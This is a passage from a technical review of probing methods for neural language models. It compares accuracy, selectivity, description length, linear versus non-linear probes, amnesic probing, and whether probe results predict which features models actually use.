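A similar disagreement arises within a single model. Researchers have used three kinds of score to decide which of ELMo's two contextual layers better represents parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang tested both layers with a linear probe, and Voita and Titov used their main network probe.

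| Probe and score | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Better layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe: accuracy | 97.2 | 96.6 | 1 |
| Linear probe: selectivity | 26.0 | 31.4 | 2 |
| Network: accuracy | 97.5 | 97.3 | 1 |
| Network: selectivity | 5.6 | 7.9 | 2 |
| Network: variational code | 85 kilobits | 103 kilobits | 1 |
| Network: online code | 96 kilobits | 115 kilobits | 1 |

The well-known figures for selectivity and description length come from different probes, but the network's selectivity can be calculated from the linguistic and control accuracies that Voita and Titov report. The disagreement remains when all the scores come from the same network, so the difference in probes did not cause it.

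A layer scores better on both accuracy and description length when it contains any information that helps predict the tags, including word identity. Its selectivity also rises when words are harder to identify from it. The linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on layer 2 than on layer 1 for parts of speech, but 6.0 points less accurate on the control task. Layer 2's selectivity is therefore 5.4 points higher, even though the probe does worse on both tasks.

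Voita and Titov's code lengths for the control task support Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that word identity is easier to find in layer 1 than in layer 2. The variational code for the random tags took 470 kilobits with layer 1 and 612 with layer 2.

Selectivity and description length disagree because selectivity compares each layer with a control task, not because capacity and bias differ. Subtracting the code length for the real tags from the code length for the random tags gives 385 kilobits for layer 1 and 509 for layer 2, so layer 2 also ranks higher by description length when the same kind of comparison is included.

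### How stable the ELMo results are

In all ten of Voita and Titov's probe designs, layer 1 had higher accuracy and shorter codes, and layer 2 had higher selectivity. The variational codes ranged from 82 to 85 kilobits for layer 1 and from 99 to 103 for layer 2. Selectivity varied much more across designs, from 5.0 to 15.6 points for layer 1, because the smaller networks memorised less.

When the probe is a network, the ranking by accuracy can change with the random seed. With one seed, the default network scored 97.48% on layer 1 and 97.31% on layer 2. With another, it scored 97.38% and 97.48%. Description length ranked the layers in the same order with all five seeds. The linear probe's accuracy gap of 0.6 points is probably more reliable, since it amounts to about 240 of the 40,117 words in the development set and training a linear probe is a convex problem.

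Whitney and colleagues later repeated the comparison on datasets of different sizes, using the same network design. The code for layer 2 was less than 1% longer than the code for layer 1 with 461 examples, but 24% longer with 474,838. Their measure, surplus description length, was 2.6 times as large for layer 2 as for layer 1.

On other tasks, description length ranks layers differently depending on which code is used. Voita and Titov also probed a version of ELMo trained on a different corpus for seven properties, including parts of speech, the names of people and places, and relations such as that between an instrument and its user. They write that layer 2 is worse than layer 1 on all the tasks, which is true of the variational code but not of the online code. The online code was slightly shorter for layer 2 on names (26 kilobits, against 27 for layer 1) and on relations (8.6 against 8.8),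 and accuracy also favoured layer 2 on these two tasks.

The two codes give more seriously conflicting results on whether training ELMo helped at all. Voita and Titov compared the trained model with a copy that had random weights above the embedding layer. On one task, deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, the variational code for layer 2 was longer for the trained model (56.8 kilobits) than for the random one (54.3 kilobits). The online code was shorter for the trained model (55 kilobits) than for the random one (65 kilobits). Both codes estimate the same quantity in theory, so a ranking based on only one of them needs some caution when the gap is a few per cent.

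The ELMo results in *Conditional probing* fall between the two conclusions. Giving the probe the word's input vector reduced layer 1's lead on parts of speech but did not reverse it. This suggests that word identity accounts for part of layer 1's lead and that selectivity overcorrects for word identity, although the remaining lead is small.

### Comparisons of later models

No later study in this literature repeats the full set of hypervolumes with error bars, but Fayyaz and colleagues offer a partial check with other models and measures. They compared BERT and XLNet with ELECTRA, a transformer trained to detect which words another network had replaced. The table gives the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed labels against wrong ones, followed by compression, the length of the uniform code divided by the length of the online code. Higher is better for both.

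| Task | BERT | XLNet | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 94.18 / 15.25 | 93.93 / 14.13 | 94.77 / 16.15 |
| Names | 95.61 / 16.87 | 95.51 / 15.46 | 96.07 / 16.88 |
| Semantic roles | 90.91 / 13.94 | 90.56 / 13.32 | 91.69 / 14.44 |
| Expressions with the same referent | 91.17 / 4.58 | 91.34 / 3.97 | 92.94 / 5.88 |
| Relations | 80.63 / 3.04 | 82.07 / 2.97 | 82.41 / 3.37 |

ELECTRA comes first on every task by both measures, although its lead over BERT in compression is negligible for names. BERT ranks above XLNet in compression on all five tasks, but XLNet has the higher F1 score on the last two.

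The reversals may come partly from a difference in the probes' inputs. The F1 scores come from probes given a mixture of all the layers, while the compression figures come from the best single layer of each model. If XLNet spreads information about relations over several layers, only a probe on the mixture could use all of it. Fayyaz and colleagues include the F1 scores only as a rough comparison of overall performance and base their conclusions about individual layers on compression.

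## Whether a linear probe is the simple choice

Researchers who want one probe rather than a frontier of probes usually choose a linear one and call it simple. They may mean that it has few parameters, low capacity, or little bias. These are separate claims, and each can be false for a linear probe.

### Three claims about linear probes

In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) gave language models written descriptions of someone turning on the spot in a room. They trained probes to predict which of four directions the person faced after each turn. They chose linear probes because these "impose a minimal inductive bias", whereas a non-linear probe may have enough capacity to solve the task by itself.

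The second half of that argument is about capacity and does not support the first half. Excluding every non-linear function is a strong form of what Wilson calls restriction bias. In the narrower sense of "bias" used here, an unpenalised linear probe may have little bias, since training on a large dataset usually reaches the same solution from any starting point. But if a linear probe is less likely to solve the task by itself, that is because its capacity is limited.

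Restricting a probe to linear functions makes an assumption about the geometry of the representation. Suppose a hidden state represents the direction a person is facing as a point on a circle, with north at (0, 1), east at (1, 0), south at (0, −1) and west at (−1, 0). A linear probe can identify the direction, because each point lies furthest in its own direction. But it cannot distinguish north or south from east or west. The two pairs share a midpoint, so no straight line puts one pair on each side. A probe that can square the coordinates can make this distinction. A researcher who used only linear probes would conclude that the model encodes the exact direction but not the coarser distinction that follows from it.

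The assumption did little harm here. Yang and colleagues also tried network probes, which were more accurate but led to the same conclusions. With both kinds of probe, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was trained on images as well as text, scored higher than the text-only LLaMA2-7B, and its accuracy on direction rose up to layer 20 and then fell.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to capacity, since Hewitt and Liang's smallest networks had fewer weights than the linear probe but could memorise more random labels. Whether a linear probe has low capacity also depends on the amount of data, because it may fit arbitrary labels when there are fewer examples than numbers in a hidden state. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) left supervised probes out of the main comparison in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* because such probes tend to overfit. The paper's datasets had only 195 to 360 examples each.

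### The structural probe

The structural probe, which dates from 2019, shows how much the word "linear" can hide. It tests whether hidden states encode a whole parse tree. The distance between two words in a tree is the number of dependency links on the path between them. In "the dog chased a cat", the path from "the" to "cat" runs through "dog" and "chased", so the distance is 3. The probe learns a matrix B and predicts the distance between words i and j as

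‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖²,

the squared straight-line distance between their hidden states after B has transformed them. Training minimises the average absolute difference between predicted and true distances over all pairs of words in a sentence. To recover a tree, researchers connect all the words using the links with the smallest total predicted distance.

The distance is squared because ordinary distances can't match the distances in some parse trees. In "the dog chased a cat yesterday", the words "dog", "cat" and "yesterday" all depend on "chased", so each is one link from "chased" and two links from the other two. For ordinary distances to match these numbers, each pair would have to lie on directly opposite sides of "chased", which is impossible for three points. Squared distances can match them. If every link in the tree has length 1 and its own direction, at right angles to all the others, then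 by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them.

The number of rows in B limits its rank. In the original experiments on ELMo and BERT, using more than 64 or 128 rows did not improve accuracy further. Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, tried ranks from 1 to 256 and found the same plateau. The probe therefore needs only a small part of the space to reach its best accuracy. But the trees also affect the rank it needs. Matching every distance exactly in a sentence of n words takes n − 1 directions, so a rank-10 probe cannot do it for any sentence longer than 11 words, whatever the language model encodes.

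Only the structural probe's first step, multiplication by a matrix B, is linear. Its prediction is a quadratic function of the hidden states because it multiplies their components together. The probe also doesn't have especially few parameters: for BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, B has 49,152 weights at rank 64 and 589,824 at full rank.

### A non-linear distance with the same number of weights

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, asked whether the linear map misses some of the syntax in BERT. Replacing it with a neural network would have added many parameters, which they considered an unfair comparison. They instead kept B and changed the formula for distance, using functions called kernels that measure the similarity of two vectors. Their most successful choice was the radial basis function, or RBF. If D is the structural probe's squared distance,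 the squared RBF distance is

2 − 2 exp(−D / 2σ²),

where σ is a fixed scale. They tested the probes on the last layer of multilingual BERT. Each cell gives the percentage of correct links, followed by the rank correlation between predicted and true distances.

| Language | Linear | Polynomial kernel | RBF kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4 / 0.674 | 50.1 / 0.575 | 61.0 / 0.694 |
| English | 58.0 / 0.738 | 59.7 / 0.764 | 62.8 / 0.721 |
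| Finnish | 59.9 / 0.756 | 57.1 / 0.740 | 63.1 / 0.738 |
| Korean | 68.6 / 0.703 | 67.6 / 0.697 | 71.9 / 0.692 |
| Tamil | 48.5 / 0.512 | 54.4 / 0.578 | 57.0 / 0.538 |
| Turkish | 58.9 / 0.678 | 55.3 / 0.642 | 61.7 / 0.684 |

The RBF probe found more correct links than the linear probe in all six languages, by 2.6 to 8.4 points, and every gain was statistically significant. A third kernel, the sigmoid, did worse than the linear probe in every language. White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge non-linearly.

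That conclusion does not follow, because the RBF distance always increases with D. With σ = 1, for example, squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 become 0.79, 1.26 and 1.73. The order stays the same, and the recovered tree depends only on that order, since one can build it by repeatedly adding the shortest link that does not close a loop. For any given B, the two probes therefore recover the same tree and have the same rank correlation. The linear probe could match the RBF probe exactly on both scores in the table by using the RBF probe's matrix.

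The gains must therefore come from training, which selected a different B. The kernel changed the probe's bias but not its capacity to recover trees. White and colleagues' explanation of the scores fits this. The squared RBF distance cannot exceed 2, while distances in a tree can be much larger. Once two words are far apart, moving them further apart hardly changes the loss, so the choice of B depends mainly on words that are close together in the tree. This should help the probe find direct links, but possibly make it less accurate on longer distances, and the rank correlation did fall in English, Finnish and Korean.

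They also suggest that the RBF kernel works because it resembles BERT's attention mechanism, which also applies an exponential function to a measure of similarity. The match is exact only if all the transformed vectors have length 1 and attention uses the same matrix for both words, but BERT uses a separate matrix for each. The resemblance might explain why training with this distance finds a good B, but it cannot show that the RBF probe can produce trees that the linear probe cannot. The polynomial kernel is a better test of non-linear encoding because it can change the order of the distances, and it beat the linear probe only in English and Tamil.

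Regularisation may account for some of the improvement. White and colleagues describe two penalties on the matrix A = BᵀB, one on its squared entries and one on its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace of A equals the sum of the squared entries of B, so the second penalty is weight decay on B and favours a low rank for the same reason that weight decay on two factors does. They credit their gains to the RBF kernel combined with regularisation but give only one result per kernel, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

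Pal and Pawar could not reproduce this work and designed their own version, which applies a non-linear function to each transformed vector before measuring the distance. On English, their RBF probe found 69.7% of links in BERT's last layer, and the linear probe found 66.7%. In the larger BERT model, the figures were 60.8% and 60.1%. As printed, their RBF formula reduces each word to a single number, which would make every recovered tree a chain. They probably applied it to each entry of the vector separately. If so, their probe can recover trees that the linear one cannot, but the evidence that this matters is a gain of three points in one model and less than one point in the other.

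### Switching off parts of BERT

A probe can also be non-linear without adding a network of its own. The subnetwork probe of Cao and colleagues, for example, switches off some of BERT's trained weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Gradient descent cannot directly adjust a switch that is either on or off, so each switch takes random values between 0 and 1 during training, and the probe learns the probability that the switch is on. A penalty on the expected share of switches that are on favors probes that use fewer weights.

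They compared this probe with a network that had one hidden layer, on ordinary BERT and on two copies with random weights. In the first copy, only the weights above the word embeddings were random, and in the second, all of them were. The scores are accuracy for parts of speech, the percentage of words given the correct head and label for parsing, and F1 for names.

| Task and probe | Trained BERT | Random above embeddings | All random |
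|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech: subnetwork | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
| Parts of speech: network | 90.25 | 86.53 | 69.16 |
| Parsing: subnetwork | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| Parsing: network | 76.65 | 54.09 | 42.81 |
| Names: subnetwork | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |
| Names: network | 84.80 | 69.35 | 53.25 |

The most impressive result is for parsing, where the subnetwork probe was 10 points better on trained BERT but no better at learning to parse from random weights. Cao and colleagues also write that the subnetwork probe has lower accuracy than the network on random models, but this is clearly true only for names in the fully random model. On parts of speech, the subnetwork probe did slightly better than the network on both damaged copies.

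The parsing score of 86.86 comes from a probe with a separate switch for every neuron. The researchers describe BERT as having 72 matrices of 768 by 768 weights, which makes about 55,000 switches. In a separate test, they used one switch per matrix, or 72 bits in total. That probe was still highly accurate on parts of speech and parsing, while the network's accuracy fell sharply when it had fewer than about 20,000 bits.

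The number of switches measures capacity in one sense. If the classifier on top were fixed, 72 switches could produce at most 2⁷² different functions. Fitting every assignment of two labels to n words requires 2ⁿ functions, so the probe could not fit every assignment for more than 72 words, whatever BERT's weights were.

But the number of functions does not determine how complicated each one is. A 72-bit mask selects among computations that use up to 42 million trained weights, and someone without BERT would need those weights as well as the mask to run the probe. Every probe depends on BERT for its hidden states, but a mask also changes how BERT computes them. A successful mask is therefore better evidence that BERT contains the machinery for parsing than that its ordinary hidden states make parse trees easy to read.

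The count also leaves out the final classifier, so 72 bits is not the complexity of the whole probe. It does not include the penalty on open switches either, which acts as a bias. When Cao and colleagues raised this penalty from 1 to 125, the parsing score fell from 86.86 to 74.49, below the network's score. The number of switches, and so the measured complexity, stayed the same.

### Results on large language models

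In larger models, linear and non-linear probes agree on some properties but not others. Li and Subramani found that both kinds of probe could predict inflection at every depth. In English, linear accuracy stayed between about 0.9 and 1.0 in all model families. Linear accuracy on lexemes began at 0.8 to 1.0 and declined in later layers, most sharply in Turkish, where it fell from 0.95 to 0.25. The non-linear probe was slightly more accurate on lexemes at most depths. Li and Subramani conclude that word identity becomes more non-linear deeper in the model.

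Their comparison suits inflection better than lexemes. A network with 64 hidden units can copy any linear probe with up to 32 labels, by using two units for each label's score. The network can therefore copy any linear probe for inflection, and the extra functions it can represent added little. Lexemes can number in the thousands, and with 5,000 lexemes and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe has about 20 million weights and the network about 580,000. The network's scores also have a rank of at most 64, apart from offsets, so there are many linear probes it cannot copy. A difference between the two on lexemes may come from this limit as well as from non-linearity. The probes also had different training objectives, since the linear one was a regression with a penalty on squared weights.

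Low capacity does not protect a probe from shallow cues either. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. They also trained the polar probe, an extension that uses angles to represent the type and direction of each link, and tested the probes on ordinary English text and 80,000 artificial sentences.

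Both probes were much better at finding links between nearby words. Adding adverbs between a subject and its verb, as in "the mouse quickly and silently moves", lowered accuracy on that link by about 40 percentage points once they were three words apart. Accuracy was also lower for links deep in the tree. The predictability of the words made little difference.

A single prepositional phrase often caused the polar probe to parse a sentence incorrectly. In sentences such as "the keys to the cabinet are big", it tended to attach the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys", and incorrect analyses outnumbered correct ones. It did worse when the nearer noun matched the subject in number, and even worse when the verb had the wrong form.

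Still, the probes did far better than a baseline based on word order alone, and usually better than distances between the raw hidden states. They therefore extracted some syntax, but they also relied on how close together words were, which was not apparent from their good average score. Most links in the training text join adjacent words, and Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that this skewed the probes. They also say the models may encode syntax along a curved surface that a linear map distorts, or may not encode it fully.

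If the training text is the cause, reducing the rank is unlikely to help, because "link neighbouring words" is a simple rule. Changing the training objective may help more. The polar probe also uses a linear map, but its training objective includes the type and direction of links, and its accuracy fell more slowly as the distance between words increased.

Changing the penalty can also change the conclusion about where a model encodes a property. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* describes linear probes trained to distinguish ordinary sentences from copies with random words inserted, deleted or shuffled. With a penalty on squared weights, probes on single layers worked well across much of the network, which suggests that the signal is widespread. But when the researchers used a penalty on absolute weights to select about ten neurons (0.01%) from across all layers,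 probes on only those neurons still worked well on BLiMP, a standard test of grammaticality.

As a control, the study tested probes on random sets of neurons, equal in size to the selected sets. Averaged over 30 draws, these probes also did better than guessing, though the selected neurons had a growing advantage as the sets became smaller. The signal therefore seems to be present in many neurons and stronger in some. Without this control, a researcher who used only the second penalty might have concluded that a few neurons are responsible for grammaticality. The choice of penalty affected how concentrated the encoding appeared, but not the conclusion that the models encode grammaticality to some extent.

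### Why linear readout might work

Saurez and colleagues argue that a transformer's architecture forces it to represent many properties linearly. Later parts of the network read the hidden states through matrices. Some of these carry information from word to word in the attention mechanism, and others turn the last hidden state into scores for the next token. The paper's theorem states that any feature read through such a matrix must lie in the same subspace in every context.

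If a matrix recovers the feature, then there is a direction w such that the product w·h, where h is the hidden state, depends only on the feature's value. Two contexts with the same value must have the same product, so their hidden states can differ only at right angles to w.

This is correct, but the premise already contains much of the conclusion. The theorem applies only to "communicable" features, and by definition a feature is communicable only if a linear map can recover it. The definition also needs to require that different values give different outputs, since otherwise a map that always returns zero would qualify. Researchers still have to find out by experiment whether part of speech, or any other given property, is communicable.

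Saurez and colleagues' own experiment is more informative. They trained small transformers to divide numbers modulo 97, but replaced the usual linear output layer with a small network. In one run, the model reached about 95% accuracy on new problems, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%. So a model can use information that a linear probe mostly misses. In other runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded. With the usual output layer, a linear probe could not miss the answer in this way, because the output layer is itself a successful linear probe.

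The researchers accept that their theorem may not cover features that a model uses through non-linear steps. Attention, for example, scores how relevant two words are to one another by multiplying their transformed hidden states, so the score is a quadratic function of the pair, as in the structural probe.

Lee and Kondor approach the choice of probe from another direction. Suppose two models give identical output scores for every input, so that

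M₁h₁ = M₂h₂,

where h₁ and h₂ are their last hidden states and M₁ and M₂ their output matrices. If M₂ loses no information about h₂, one can solve for h₂ as a linear function of h₁. Once offsets are included, the two sets of hidden states differ by an affine map, which is an invertible linear map plus a shift. Since the models behave identically, Lee and Kondor argue that a probe family should not favour one set of coordinates over the other. For every probe on h₁, it should contain a probe that gives the same scores on h₂.

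They prove that if the family must also be a finite-dimensional linear space, which means that every probe is a weighted sum of a fixed, finite list of functions, then the only families that meet this condition are the polynomials up to some degree and the trivial family that contains only zero. Linear probes with offsets are the polynomials up to degree 1, and degree 2 adds all squares and products of two numbers. They also tested a general version of the compass example, with 2N points around a circle and alternating labels. For every N from 2 to 8, polynomials of degree N − 1 did no better than guessing, while those of degree N were almost perfect.

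A network with 64 hidden units can absorb any affine map into its first layer, so this family of probes does not depend on the choice of coordinates. It fails the theorem's other requirement, that the sum of any two probes in the family also be in the family, because the sum of two such networks may need 128 hidden units. Rank-limited linear probes fail this requirement too, since adding two rank-1 matrices can give a matrix of rank 2. Lee and Kondor use the requirement to define a shallow probe, but there are other reasonable ways to limit capacity.

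Their principle is more useful for judging measures of complexity. The table shows whether each measure stays the same when a researcher changes the coordinates of the hidden states and adjusts the probe so that its scores don't change.

| Measure | After a rotation | After rescaling one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial degree | Same | Same |
| Rank | Same | Same |
| Number of hidden units | Same | Same |
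| Sum of squared weights | Same | Can change |
| Nuclear norm | Same | Can change |
| Sum of absolute weights | Can change | Can change |
| Number of neurons used | Can change | Same |

By this standard, rank is a better measure than the nuclear norm for comparing two models. But Lee and Kondor derive the principle only for the last layer, and they note that the relevant changes of coordinates may differ in earlier layers.

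In their main experiment on language, the task is to tell whether a subject and a verb agree in number. They used linear probes to compute 30 scores for each word, then gave the pair's 60 scores to a second probe. The table gives the probability that the second probe scores a random agreeing pair higher than a random non-agreeing one.

| Model | Linear | One product of two linear functions | Full quadratic |
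|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.733 | 0.901 | 0.819 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.740 | 0.930 | 0.855 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.755 | 0.955 | 0.872 |

The middle probe also includes linear terms and has at most 183 parameters. The full quadratic has 1,891 and can compute every function the middle probe can, but it overfitted. Limiting capacity therefore improved accuracy here, but restricting the probe further to linear functions reduced it.

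Lee and Kondor paired subjects and verbs from different sentences, so Pythia had never processed the two words together. Its hidden states could encode only whether each word was singular or plural, and the second probe had to compute whether the two matched. The second probe's gain over the linear probe therefore does not show that Pythia encodes agreement non-linearly.

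## Whether either measure predicts what the model uses

A probe can find a property that has no effect on the model's output. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes adding one neuron to a layer of a language model. The neuron's value is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, and it has no outgoing connections, so the model's output stays the same for every input. After training on very few examples, a rank-1 linear probe can read gender perfectly from this neuron alone. Gender would count as easy to extract by measures of both capacity and inductive bias, because these measures depend only on the hidden states and the labels, not on how later layers use the hidden states.

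Researchers can therefore use a model's behaviour to test complexity measures without first agreeing on what "simple" should mean. If the properties that one measure rates as easy to extract are more often the ones a model relies on, they have a reason to prefer that measure. The extra neuron shows that no measure can be right in every case, but a measure could still be right most of the time if trained models rarely contained easily readable information that they did not use.

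### Properties that a task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found that trained models carry information that their task does not require. They studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From the 392,702 training pairs of a standard dataset, they selected 69,652 in which both main verbs are in the past tense, so tense alone cannot help a model choose among the three answers. They trained one network on these pairs and another on equally many ordinary pairs, then probed both for tense. They did the same for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and the object.

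The table gives probe accuracy for a recurrent network that averages its hidden states. In each cell, the first figure comes from ordinary training pairs and the second from pairs with the property held constant. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Pre-trained word vectors | Word vectors learned from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 / 82.8 | 63.8 / 63.1 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 / 78.8 | 68.5 / 69.1 |
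| Number of the object | 76.1 / 75.5 | 63.9 / 63.8 |

The probes predicted the property about as well when the network's task did not require it. Much of their accuracy came from the pre-trained word vectors, not from training on the task. Memorising word types cannot explain the results, because the words that carried the property in the test data did not occur in the probe's training data. A control task tests what the probe learns by itself, so it does not show whether the model uses the property.

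Holding tense constant makes it useless for the task without training the network to discard it. The network trained on ordinary pairs may not have relied on tense either. The selection was also imperfect, since the automatic tense labels agreed with an established set only 89% of the time. The experiment shows that a probe can succeed on a property the task does not need, but it does not show how often this happens in practice.

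For more control, Ravichander and colleagues used an artificial task in which a network had to decide whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. They inserted a c at a random position in half of the strings, which was irrelevant to the task. Probes of every size they tried, from 10 to 1,000 units in one or two layers, detected the c well above chance, so limiting the probe's capacity did not prevent it from detecting a property the task didn't need. Shrinking the network did make the c harder to detect. The researchers did not compute description lengths, so it is unclear whether unneeded properties have longer codes than needed ones.

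### Removing a property

A more direct test is to remove a property from the hidden states and check whether the model's predictions get worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for the property, projected the hidden states to remove variation along the directions the probe used, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until a probe did little better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

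The table shows the results for BERT's last layer. BERT received the whole sentence, including the word it had to predict, so its predictions were correct about 94% of the time before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
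| Parts of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Parts of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could detect the start and end of phrases fairly well, but removing this information did not harm BERT's predictions. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions. The result for dependency labels is less informative, because removing 738 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional hidden states was almost as harmful as removing the label information.

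A probe's rank, as a measure of complexity, shows how few directions are enough to read a property, but it is a poor guide to how many directions carry that property. A rank-1 probe is enough to separate two labels, yet the researchers had to remove 36 directions before linear probes could no longer detect the start of a phrase.

Elazar and colleagues report almost no rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal, less than 0.1 in absolute value. This result depends heavily on how accuracy is measured. When the properties are ranked by how far the probe beats the most common label, the correlation with damage is 0.77. But ranking the properties by damage gives exactly the same order as ranking them by the number of directions removed, and subtracting the damage caused by removing random directions reduces the correlation to 0.52. With only six properties, a rank correlation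 has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so these data cannot establish whether probe accuracy predicts use. The phrase results are better evidence, since they show directly that a readable property can be unimportant at a given layer.

The effect of removing phrase boundaries depended on the layer. When the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing these boundaries from the middle layers did reduce accuracy, so BERT may use this information there and merely carry it to the last layer. The effect of removing information also varied between types of word. With the target word hidden, removing the 12 part-of-speech tags from the last layer cut accuracy on determiners, such as "the", from 82% to 17%, but accuracy on nouns only from 43% to 34%.

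The method also depends on probe capacity, because it removes only what a linear probe can find. A later layer might still recover the property non-linearly, and in some cases probes on later layers did recover much of it. The method can also remove other features that correlate with the property. To check for this, the researchers gave BERT the correct labels as extra inputs and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered almost completely for the 45 part-of-speech tags, to 92.7%, but only to 73.8% for dependency labels, which suggests that the method had removed more than dependency information.

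### Predicting which feature a model will rely on

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested whether a bias-type measure predicts model behaviour in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. They wanted to explain why fine-tuned models often rely on a shortcut even though probes can find a better feature in their hidden states. For example, a fine-tuned BERT judged that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two sentences share all their words. In its training data, the first sentence did imply the second in 90% of the pairs with this kind of overlap. But probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT with over 90% accuracy.

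Their experiments use a target feature, which always determines the correct label, and a shortcut, which often occurs with it. At first, every training example has both features or neither, so a model can rely on either one. The researchers then add examples that have only the shortcut and carry the negative label. A model that needs more of these examples before it stops relying on the shortcut has a stronger preference for it.

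They measured how easily a model could extract each feature by the length of the feature's online code, which is short when the model learns to detect the feature from few examples. Relative ease is the code length for the shortcut divided by the code length for the target, so a high value means the target is comparatively easy to extract.

In the artificial task, a small recurrent network classified sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always the presence of the number 2, and its code length was about 0.4 kilobits.

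| Target feature | Code length of the target | Relative ease |
|---|---|---|
| The number 1 occurs | 0.29 kilobits | 1.259 |
| The first two numbers are equal | 176 kilobits | 0.002 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are equal | 242 kilobits | 0.001 |
| The first and last numbers are equal | 398 kilobits | 0.001 |

The network made no errors with the easiest target once 0.1% of the training examples contained the shortcut without the target, but with the hardest it kept making errors even when such examples made up a large share of the data. The two longest codes exceed the roughly 200 kilobits needed to send the labels without a model, because the network overfitted the early blocks and made confident mistakes on the next ones. The exact lengths therefore mean little, but the ranking of the targets is plausible.

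The natural-language task was to judge whether English sentences are grammatical. The target features concerned agreement between subject and verb, words such as "ever" that need a negative context, and sentences with a missing object, such as "I know what you recognized". The shortcuts included sentence length, tense and whether certain words appeared. For instance, "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical and contains a negation. "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" also contains a negation but is ungrammatical, so it is evidence against using negation as a shortcut.

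For each of 20 target-shortcut pairs, the researchers found the lowest share of shortcut-only examples at which a fine-tuned model achieved an F1 score above 0.99. The table gives the rank correlation between this share and each of three predictors. A negative value for relative ease means models tended to need a smaller share when the target was easier relative to the shortcut.

| Model | Target's code alone | Shortcut's code alone | Relative ease |
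|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.44 | −0.71 | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | −0.73 | −0.74 |
| T5 | 0.48 | −0.27 | −0.67 |
| GPT-2 | −0.08 | −0.45 | −0.50 |
| Recurrent network with fixed word vectors | 0.36 | −0.49 | −0.58 |

Relative ease predicted behaviour fairly well, especially for BERT. When the target was much easier than the shortcut, T5 learned the correct rule even without examples that contradicted the shortcut. But the target's code length alone was a weak predictor, and for RoBERTa the shortcut's code length alone did almost as well as the ratio of the two. This matters for ordinary probing studies, which usually report a score for a grammatical property without measuring the simpler features that compete with it.

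### What the correlations show about bias

These results support bias-type measures in one respect. Each model had the same architecture for all 20 pairs, so the capacity of its family cannot explain why it needed more evidence for some pairs than for others. BERT and T5 also scored above 99% on every target feature when Lovering and colleagues tested each feature in isolation. Both models could therefore represent the right rule, but how readily they learned it varied across pairs.

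But the study did not compare description length with the main alternatives. For example, the smallest rank at which a probe detects a feature is a capacity-type score that can also vary between features, and it might predict behaviour just as well. The researchers also tried another bias-type measure, the area under the validation loss curve. It gave similar correlations for the four transformers, from −0.56 to −0.81, but the correlation disappeared for the recurrent network.

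The predictor is also close to the outcome. The researchers did not freeze the model when they computed the codes, so the codes measure how quickly the whole network learns a feature, not how easily a separate probe reads it. In the natural-language task, they measured the target's code by training the model to separate sentences with both features from sentences with only the shortcut, which is the same distinction the model later has to make during fine-tuning. It would be surprising if the code and the outcome were unrelated, and a code computed from frozen hidden states might predict the outcome less well.

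Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that ease of extraction causes a model to use a feature. They suggest testing this by first training a model on another task that makes the feature easier to extract. Their results also concern which features a model comes to use when it learns a new task. BERT could use grammar quite differently when it predicts missing words, which is the behavior amnesic probing examines.

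### Testing how a model extrapolates

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, dispense with a separate probe. Their "inductive bias probe" tests whether a model trained to predict sequences has learned a given account of the world behind them, such as the positions on a game board. The procedure for a finite set of states is:

1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1.
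2. Fine-tune the model on 100 sequences, each labelled according to the state it leads to.
3. Record the model's predictions on new sequences.
4. Repeat with 100 different random labellings.

If the model generalises according to the states, it should make the same prediction for two sequences that lead to the same board, and often make different predictions for sequences that lead to different boards. The researchers measure the two tendencies separately, because a model that always predicts 0 would do perfectly on the first and fail the second. On both scales, a score of 1 is perfect and a score of 0 is uninformative.

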